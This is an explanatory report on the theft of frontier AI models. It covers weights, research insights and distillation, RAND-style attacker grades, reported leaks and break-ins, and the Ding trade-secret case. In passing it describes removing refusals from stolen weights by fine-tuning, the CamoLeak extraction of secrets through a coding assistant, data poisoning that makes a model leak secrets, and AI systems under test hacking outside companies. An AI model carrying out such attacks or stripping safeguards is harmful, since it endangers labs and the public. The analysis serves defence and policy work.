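# Theft of frontier AI models: how likely it is and what regulation could do

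## Defining what can be stolen, and by whom

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that train such models, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly keep their best models on servers they control and charge customers for answers. Theft, in the broad sense, means obtaining such a model, or enough to rebuild or imitate it, without the lab's permission. Labs have always had a commercial reason to prevent this. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose scale later work builds on, added that preventing theft may become a matter of national security because future models could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

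### What the weights are

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Training software sets the weights by feeding the network an example, measuring how far its output was from the right one, shifting the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

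Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights. The chip time, the cleaned data and the researchers' improvements all go into choosing these numbers, but the list is an ordinary computer file that can be copied perfectly with almost no effort. RAND estimated that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Sending two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. A thief who spreads the transfer over a month needs only about six megabits per second, roughly one high-definition video stream. Still, the size of the file helps the defender, because a lab can watch for terabytes leaving a building or limit how fast they leave, which it cannot do for a two-page document.

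Running a model from the file is called inference. It also takes chips and power, though very little compared with training. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, and many more employees have to know it. An expert may also be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

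### Why a copy runs without the developer's controls

Customers use a closed model by sending requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. The lab's servers run the model and send back the answers, so customers never have access to the weights. The lab can log or block requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. These controls are on the lab's machines, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

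A stolen copy of the weights keeps one safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. But whoever holds the weights can remove it with a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 study, said there is "almost nothing to stop" the abuse of a model once an attacker has its weights.

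Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that these models' safeguards are easier to remove, that developers can hardly monitor their use, and that nobody can recall a release once people have stored copies of it. They expect a stolen closed model to pose similar but worse risks, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. Theft of published models is outside the scope of this report, since guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

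### Weights, insights and behaviour

A thief may want algorithmic insights as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train or better at reasoning. A rival may also settle for copying the model's behaviour, as seen in its answers. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" until the student takes on some of the teacher's abilities. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

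The three differ in size, location and ease of copying:

- Weights run to terabytes, can sit on a small number of guarded servers, and copy exactly once someone has reached them and found a way to get the data out.
- Insights may fit into a few sentences, are scattered over code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and can leave the building in a conversation.
- Behaviour has no fixed size and no vault, since the lab sells it to the public; anyone with an account can collect it answer by answer, but the result is an imitation and not the model itself.

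Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumes that a thief must move about two terabytes a month to steal weights but only about one kilobyte to steal insights. Dean describes this as a factor of around a million, but the two figures give a factor of two billion. At that ratio, a limit on outgoing data that would delay a weight thief by 60 years would delay an insight thief by about a second.

Stealing weights also gives the thief a working model straight away, whereas a stolen insight is only a better way to build one, useful to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who had learned of this technique before publication could have used it to make every model they later trained more useful. The two kinds of theft overlap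 somewhat, since access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques that went into them.

Labs have difficulty telling from users' behaviour which of them are copying a model. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, API queries sent to distil a model look the same as legitimate ones.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

Whether a lab could be robbed depends on who the attacker is. RAND therefore graded attacks by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5, and defined a corresponding security level (SL) for each grade. The table uses the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them. Its figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

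| Attacker grade | Typical operations | Team | Duration | Budget | Protection that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with some security skills | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; able groups on low-priority targets | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
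| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops criminal groups and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
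| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

RAND based the scale on expert judgement, interviewing 32 people from frontier labs, the security industry and government. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' software and sending in soldiers. The experts rated how feasible each vector is for each attacker grade, from one to five. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker could plausibly use the vector it counters. Eight vectors were rated infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those above it, which is a large part of why SL4 requires so much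 more than SL3. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to insights in 2026, they listed 44 vectors and kept the same attacker grades.

So the important distinction is between SL3, which defends against criminals and insiders, and SL4 and SL5, which defend against states. SL5 also requires measures that RAND judged nobody could fully put in place in 2024. An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, or who is bribed, coerced or tricked into helping. A lab at SL2 has no defence designed against its own staff. RAND put insiders at the same level as crime syndicates because it thought the two take about the same investment to stop, although the measures only partly overlap.

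The table ranks operations rather than the actors who run them. The same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. The budgets cover only the specific operation, so they understate a state's resources, which include tools, access and stolen credentials collected over many years. A web browser flaw that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to find or buy may cost such a service almost nothing to reuse. Many of these flaws are zero-days, meaning that the people who could fix them do not yet know about them. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state. A lab is in a considerably worse position than the table implies if its own government wants the weights and is willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

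RAND attached no number to the word "likely", but Dean counts a system as reaching a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal the weights within two months. If such a system faces ten independent attempts of that grade, the chance that it stops all ten is only about 60%. A lab's level also depends on its weakest protection, so a lab with excellent network security and a forgotten, poorly protected second copy of the weights is only about as secure as that copy.

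### Use, leak, theft, and what the public hears about

News reports and policy papers often use "stolen" for several different events. The differences matter here because each event leaves different evidence behind.

Unauthorised use means getting answers out of a model against the lab's rules without taking its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the account is right, the three labs obtained a large amount of the models' output without taking any weights.

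In a leak, the weights or an insight become public through someone who held them legitimately, whether by carelessness or on purpose. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking beyond recall. In a theft, a particular party takes a copy for itself, with or without a break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the transfer as the unauthorised act, whatever access rights the person had, so an engineer who sells files that the job allowed them to open is a thief. An intruder who reads a lab's email has breached the lab, but a model is stolen only when a complete and usable copy reaches machines that the thief controls. RAND's feasibility scores can mislead here, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain.

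A lab may never detect the theft of its model. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab must notice the copying itself or traces of the intrusion. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers planted spying software in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had roughly 14 months of undetected access. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a model theft that stayed hidden for as long might surface only after the victim had lost its lead over freely available models. Although investigators know which networks the SolarWinds attackers entered, the public still has no full account of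 what they copied.

Victims who detect an intrusion must still decide whether to announce it, and they have reasons to keep quiet or play down the damage. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attribution, or naming the culprit, requires a different kind of evidence, which connects the intrusion to a person or a government. Investigators linked the SolarWinds intrusion to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's case involved detection, announcement and attribution, but no theft of weights.

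A law that requires labs to report thefts can narrow the gap between thefts detected and thefts announced, but it does nothing about thefts that nobody has noticed. Sanctions and prosecutions also require identifying who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues write that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which covers only announced thefts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs detect half of all thefts and a third of those become public. One theft in six would then become public, and if two had taken place, there would be about a 69% chance that neither was publicly known.

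## Reading the record of leaks and break-ins

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, and a year later that still seems to be true. Several leaks, break-ins and cases of unauthorised use at AI labs are publicly known, most of them from 2026. Intruders have read internal messages and source code, and contractors have used one of the most capable models without permission. How each case became public matters almost as much as what the intruder reached, because it shows which kinds of theft the public would be likely to hear about.

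### Leaked weights

The best-known loss of weights was a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Nobody had to break into Meta, because it had already sent the files to people outside the company. A smaller case followed in January 2024, when an unidentified model appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French lab Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by a customer's employee.

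Neither model was the most capable of its time. Both leaks became public almost immediately because whoever copied the files wanted other people to have them.

News reports also use "leak" when people share access to a model rather than a copy of it, which is much easier to undo. In November 2024, a group of testers with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a page in protest where anyone could use the model. They had shared their access tokens, which work like passwords, but the model itself stayed on OpenAI's servers. Digital Trends reported that someone revoked the page's access after about three hours.

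### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their newest technology, and copied details from the discussions. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach*, the hacker did not reach customer data or the code behind the company's AI systems. 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not notify the FBI, because it had concluded that the hacker was not working for a state. The company never announced the break-in, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. The forum could plausibly have contained algorithmic insights, so the loss may have been more serious than it appears, even though no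 code was stolen.

In May 2026 attackers reached OpenAI's source code through a supplier. They published malicious versions of a software package, 84 of them within six minutes according to Tech Jack Solutions, to outrun automated scanners. Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded the package. The attackers stole login details from those devices and used them to open a limited set of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI said the attackers had accessed no user data and that it had found no evidence that its production systems, which run its live services, were compromised.

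Four months later, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, did something similar on purpose. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that they broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a model made by its rival Anthropic. The break-in took under 72 hours, according to Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026). The team says it accessed an internal code repository and then reported the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Hacktron's claim concerns code, not weights, but three people working for three days is less effort than the several weeks of one professional that RAND allowed for an OC2 operation. RAND drew up those grades before AI models could do so much of the work.

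In October, Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, relays Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and went through business software that Anthropic was using. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached customer conversations, source code or weights. The two companies disagree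 about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

The case that came closest to a frontier model involved contractors rather than an outside break-in. In spring 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which supply people to write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on Anthropic's own risk report. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and reached neither customer data nor the core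 networks. Anthropic ended the misuse by cutting off a key, but that would not have stopped someone from using a stolen copy of the weights. Its response was fast, but its detection was much worse, because the misuse had gone on for weeks and someone else noticed it.

Two other incidents have been reported, but little is public about what they yielded. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Tangermann reports that in October 2026 authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. A hidden microphone could pick up an insight but not weights. In September, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) still had an open question on whether anyone took OpenAI weights in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

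Intruders in these cases repeatedly reached messages and code, but they did not reach weights in any case with a published outcome. The labs may guard their weights better than the rest, but these incidents are poor evidence of that. Hacktron and Cathedral were looking for flaws to report, and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. The contractors wanted to use the models. None of them is known to have tried to take the weights, so we can learn little from them about how a determined thief would fare.

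Most accounts of what intruders did not reach also come from the victims, who have reason to play down the damage. Tech Jack Solutions makes this point about the May 2026 case, in which no independent forensic examination had confirmed OpenAI's account.

### What an empty record can rule out

An empty public record could mean that no thefts have happened or that several have stayed hidden. The more likely a theft is to become public, the more strongly an empty record suggests that none have happened.

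If that chance is p and there have been n thefts, each becoming public independently of the others, the probability that all of them stay hidden is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability for a few invented values, including the one in six from the earlier example.

| Thefts that took place | p = 5% | p = 1 in 6 | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% | 13% | 0.8% |
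| 10 | 60% | 16% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Someone might start out thinking there were either no thefts or three, with equal probability. If four in five thefts become public, the empty record should make them more than 99% confident that there were none. If only one in six does, their confidence should rise from 50% to just 63%, and there would have to be 17 thefts before the chance of an empty record fell below 5%. So two people can agree on every reported incident and still disagree widely about how many thefts there have been, because they disagree about p, the chance that a theft becomes public.

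The calculation wrongly treats all thefts alike. A criminal who steals a model to sell it, post it or demand a ransom has to tell someone, so p is fairly high. For the same reason, the LLaMA files were public within days of being copied. An intelligence service gains nothing from publicity. The empty record is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not been stealing frontier models for resale, but much weaker evidence that states have not been stealing them.

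How the known cases surfaced points the same way. Hacktron and Cathedral reported themselves, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about the contractors, and a newspaper revealed the forum break-in. A competent spy would try to avoid exposure in any of these ways. Even a break-in that leaves records can go unnoticed until someone has a reason to search them. Anthropic discovered that AI systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its records (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

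Delays in detection and disclosure make the record even weaker for recent thefts. The public heard about the forum break-in about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did, and the SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about as long. With a 15-month lag, the record in December 2026 would be reasonably complete only up to about September 2025. It is therefore least informative about the models most worth stealing, such as Mythos Preview, which are newer than that.

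### The argument from missing copies

A security official at a leading AI lab reportedly told an employee that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own work had emerged in China. The founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, described the conversation to The Washington Times (2024) after interviewing insiders at leading labs about security. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, paraphrased the reasoning as "so therefore they must not have stolen". The story reached the newspaper through an insider and then Gladstone, with no lab named, so it may not reflect any lab's considered position. But the argument is a natural one, and it can be tested.

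The absence of a stolen model in public is evidence against theft only if a thief would probably have released something recognisable. A company that stole a model to win customers might well do so. An intelligence service might keep the model to itself and use it for hacking or for sorting intercepted messages. A rival lab might study the weights to improve its own model, or fine-tune the stolen one and present it under another name. Every thief also has a reason to wait, because releasing a stolen model warns the victim to look for the security hole. Labs release new models every few months, so continued access may be worth more than any single model.

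Suppose that before looking for copies, a lab puts the chance that someone has stolen its model at 30%. If a thief would be a pirate, with a 90% chance of revealing the copy, finding no copy should lower the estimate to about 4%. If a thief would be a spy, with only a 20% chance of revealing it, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The official was talking about spies, so the absence of visible copies is very weak evidence that no theft occurred.

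A similar model appearing in China would not have proved theft either. A developer can get close to the leading closed models without stealing weights, by doing its own research, using published papers or distilling other models.

Gladstone's founders went too far in the other direction. Edouard Harris, the firm's technology chief, told the newspaper that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example. The firm did report lax practice, such as staff working on laptops in a nearby Starbucks. This makes theft easier, and so more likely, but it doesn't show that a theft took place. The same is true of the Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins.

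### Evidence that would tell rare theft from hidden theft

A search that finds no theft is evidence that none occurred if the search would probably have detected one. A case at Anthropic, which concerned biological misuse and not theft, shows how a lack of warnings can be uninformative. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters and the logging of flagged traffic on Anthropic's contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The lack of warnings up to then was not evidence that the platforms were safe, because the system that would have raised them was off.

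Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, however, and later used a model to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none this time is real evidence that there was none, although its strength depends on how well the model did the flagging. Anthropic also concluded that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

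For theft of weights, the equivalent of the transcripts is a record of all data leaving the machines that store the weights. Copying terabytes leaves a trace in such a record even if the thief spreads the transfer over months. The record has to be complete, be out of the intruder's reach, and go back far enough to cover an intrusion as long as the SolarWinds one. A lab that could show an outside examiner such a record, with every large transfer accounted for, would have much better evidence that its weights had not been stolen than a lab that merely knows of no theft.

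Labs can also measure how often they miss thefts. A lab could hire a team to smuggle out a dummy file as large as its weights, without warning the staff who monitor the network. If the staff caught all 20 of 20 attempts, the true detection rate would very probably be at least 86%. At 86%, the chance of missing three real thefts in a row would be about 0.3%. The estimate holds only for thieves about as skilled as the hired team, so if the team imitated a crime syndicate, the lab would learn little about its ability to detect theft by a state.

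Cathedral's intrusion was an unplanned version of this kind of test, on less sensitive systems. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the same flaws. That lack of evidence is more reassuring if the monitoring flagged most of Cathedral's steps, since it would then probably have caught another intruder too. If it flagged only a few, it could have missed a quieter one.

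Governments hold a different part of the evidence. A theft by a foreign intelligence service might show up in the service's intercepted communications, or in a defector's account, before it shows up in the lab's logs. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A government, however, may not see the lab's logs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, and one of its scenarios is the theft of a powerful model's weights from an American developer. Someone who could compare the logs with the intelligence could estimate the number of thefts far better than anyone working from news reports.

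If a first theft is publicly confirmed, the count will still need adjusting for thefts that haven't become public, as the empty record does now. At a rate of one theft in six becoming public, one confirmed case would suggest about six in total.

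## Accounting for stolen ideas and copied answers

A lab that guarded its weights perfectly could still have its research ideas taken and its models' behaviour copied. Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and paying customers can use a model's answers to imitate it. There is more public evidence of these losses than of stolen weights. A US jury has convicted an engineer of stealing Google's AI secrets, and US security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through their answers.

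### What an idea is worth

Research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose techniques were a year out of date would need about $280 million of computing to match a rival's $100 million training run. Learning everything the rival had worked out that year would save the lab about $180 million on one run, and more on later ones. The real saving would be smaller, because labs publish some techniques and competitors rediscover others.

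Who can use a stolen insight depends on how much computing power it takes to apply. A better network design or a better way of cleaning training data is of little use to a thief without a large stock of chips. Techniques for improving a finished model, or for getting better answers out of it, take little computing power to apply, so a small group could use them on an open-weight model.

Some insights involve a lot of material, such as a custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party.

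Dean, whose forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, counts stealing a single kilobyte as a successful theft if it is among the ten most useful kilobytes of information that a lab produced in the past month. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, or about a minute of speech. Dean estimated in 2025 that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get one of these insights. These are informed guesses, but even if they were wrong by a large factor, insights would still be easier to move than weights.

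### How thieves could get at ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to extend RAND's work to cover insights as well as weights. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed in writing, and the team ran eight interviews. The experts judged whether each attack vector was feasible for each of RAND's five attacker grades, and how well security measures would counter it. The team converted these judgments to a five-point scale and compared the feasibility ratings with the security ratings to find where the draft security levels were too weak or too strict. The list of participants' specialities has eight entries for security engineering and leadership but only one for AI research. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how secrets leak than for deciding which secrets matter, which the team leaves to the labs.

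Of the 44 vectors in the result, 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The other six mostly exist because people can overhear an idea, read it off a screen or remember it:

- drawing information out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
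- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. These routes depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An amateur is unlikely to find a zero-day in a lab's software, but anyone can ask a researcher at a conference what they are working on. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. People who have left may not realise that the way they learned to do something is a secret. The experts also thought amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. The ratings don't measure how often anyone uses these routes.

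Labs' own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a technique from a project that its user is not allowed to see. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, which extracted source code and access keys from private repositories through GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat.

### Dividing up what people know

Staff need a lab's ideas to do their jobs, so the lab can't simply lock them away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central measure. The lab divides its secrets into compartments and gives each employee access only to the ones their work requires. Few people then know everything, so a thief who compromises one person usually gets only part of what the lab knows.

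They illustrate this with an invented lab. One team has developed a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing a model needs. A researcher on another team, who chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. The table shows how her request would be handled at each of the five insight security levels (ISLs), which correspond to the same grades of attacker as the security levels for weights.

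| Level | How the lab divides knowledge | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No division, only ordinary security such as logins and encryption | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, separate non-disclosure agreements and monitored transfers | A summary without the techniques themselves, sent through a logged channel |
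| ISL4 | A separate set of encryption keys for each compartment | A similar summary, approved by two people and marked so that a leaked copy leads back to her |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A similar summary, carried by hand on a storage device; she never learns who wrote it |

From ISL2 upwards, she gets the answer she needs without seeing the recipe. The measures for protecting insights are added to those for protecting weights, but a lab can aim for a different level for each. It might protect its weights to SL4 and its insights only to ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

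How much compartments help depends on how many insiders are disloyal. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the people with access are leaking to a foreign power, which he considers roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is leaking is more than 99% among 1,000 people, 63% among 200 and 10% among 20. Splitting 200 people into ten compartments of 20 still leaves a 63% chance that something leaks, but a single spy gets only about a tenth of the secrets.

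The 10% figure is probably too low, because a foreign intelligence service that finds out which 20 people hold the best secret will concentrate on them. Compartments also do little to protect an insight that is valuable on its own and fits in a paragraph, because one disloyal person in the right compartment can still pass it on.

The burden on staff rises steeply with each security level. At ISL3, staff can't use their own devices for research, and the lab monitors their behaviour for signs of theft. ISL4 adds strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. At ISL5, nobody works on insights from home, and some researchers might have to live on site. Compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. The experts agreed that compartments were necessary but disagreed about how strict they should be. Most accepted both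 that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether a given lab's insights justified that burden.

### Prosecuting the person who took the files

The main criminal case over stolen AI secrets is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after he began copying.

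The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, but contained no model weights. At about three kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 pages come to six megabytes. That is several thousand times Dean's kilobyte, but less than a three-hundred-thousandth of two terabytes. No monitoring system designed to catch the theft of weights would detect a transfer that small.

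In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the accused intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Prosecutors showed that Ding had cited China's national AI policy to investors and applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, telling it that he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled the evidence on this point insufficient and threw out the espionage counts, but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

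Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts and Ding was appealing his conviction.

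A prosecution like this can punish a thief and may deter others, although a one-year sentence is a modest deterrent for someone who hopes to found a company on the stolen material. Prosecutors also need evidence, which Ding left by copying files into an account under his own name. An engineer who memorised the best ideas and explained them to a new employer would leave far less of it.

Companies can sue as well, but hiring a rival's staff is legal. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in 2025 over engineers who had left to join OpenAI, it had to argue that OpenAI had also wrongfully obtained its secrets. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. The law therefore protects documents and code much better than it protects what people remember, including short insights, which are easy to remember.

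Trade-secret law can do even less about a state that benefits from a theft. If a foreign government gains from a theft it never ordered, the espionage charge fails, as it did against Ding. If the government did order the theft, it probably holds the best evidence, and the people responsible will not come to an American court. Even after a conviction, the people who learned the secrets still know them.

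The US government can still impose sanctions on the companies involved, even if they have not been convicted of a crime. In October 2026 the State Department used a 2023 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, to sanction Ding's company Zhisuan and four other entities. These were MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan its first capital in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network. That could hurt an investment firm that wants American backers, but it has little effect on a company that raises its money in China. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

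### How a model learns from another model's answers

A developer can also learn from the lab's model instead of its staff. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions in an area such as programming and collects the answers. It discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see if it works, and then trains its own model, called the student, to produce the rest.

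This training works one token at a time. The student takes the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software applies a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability the student gave the token the teacher produced. The penalty is about 2.3 if p is 10% and about 0.1 if p is 90%. The software adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, so the student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would.

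The student gets better at the kinds of question the developer asked the teacher, and it also picks up the teacher's style. It learns more if the answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step working that some models write before answering, because it can imitate the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

Distillation does not transfer the weights or the architecture, and it teaches little about subjects the questions didn't cover. Answers also carry less information than the weights would, because an answer shows only the tokens the teacher model produced, whereas someone with the weights can also see the probability it assigned to every alternative. The developer doing the copying still needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it.

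The teacher's refusals of harmful requests carry over to the copy only if its developer includes them in the training examples. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation lets foreign companies strip out safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). To do so, these companies may only need to leave the refusals out of the training data. Kratsios also wrote that the copies fall short of the originals but let foreign companies sell similar models for less.

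### The evidence against six Chinese companies

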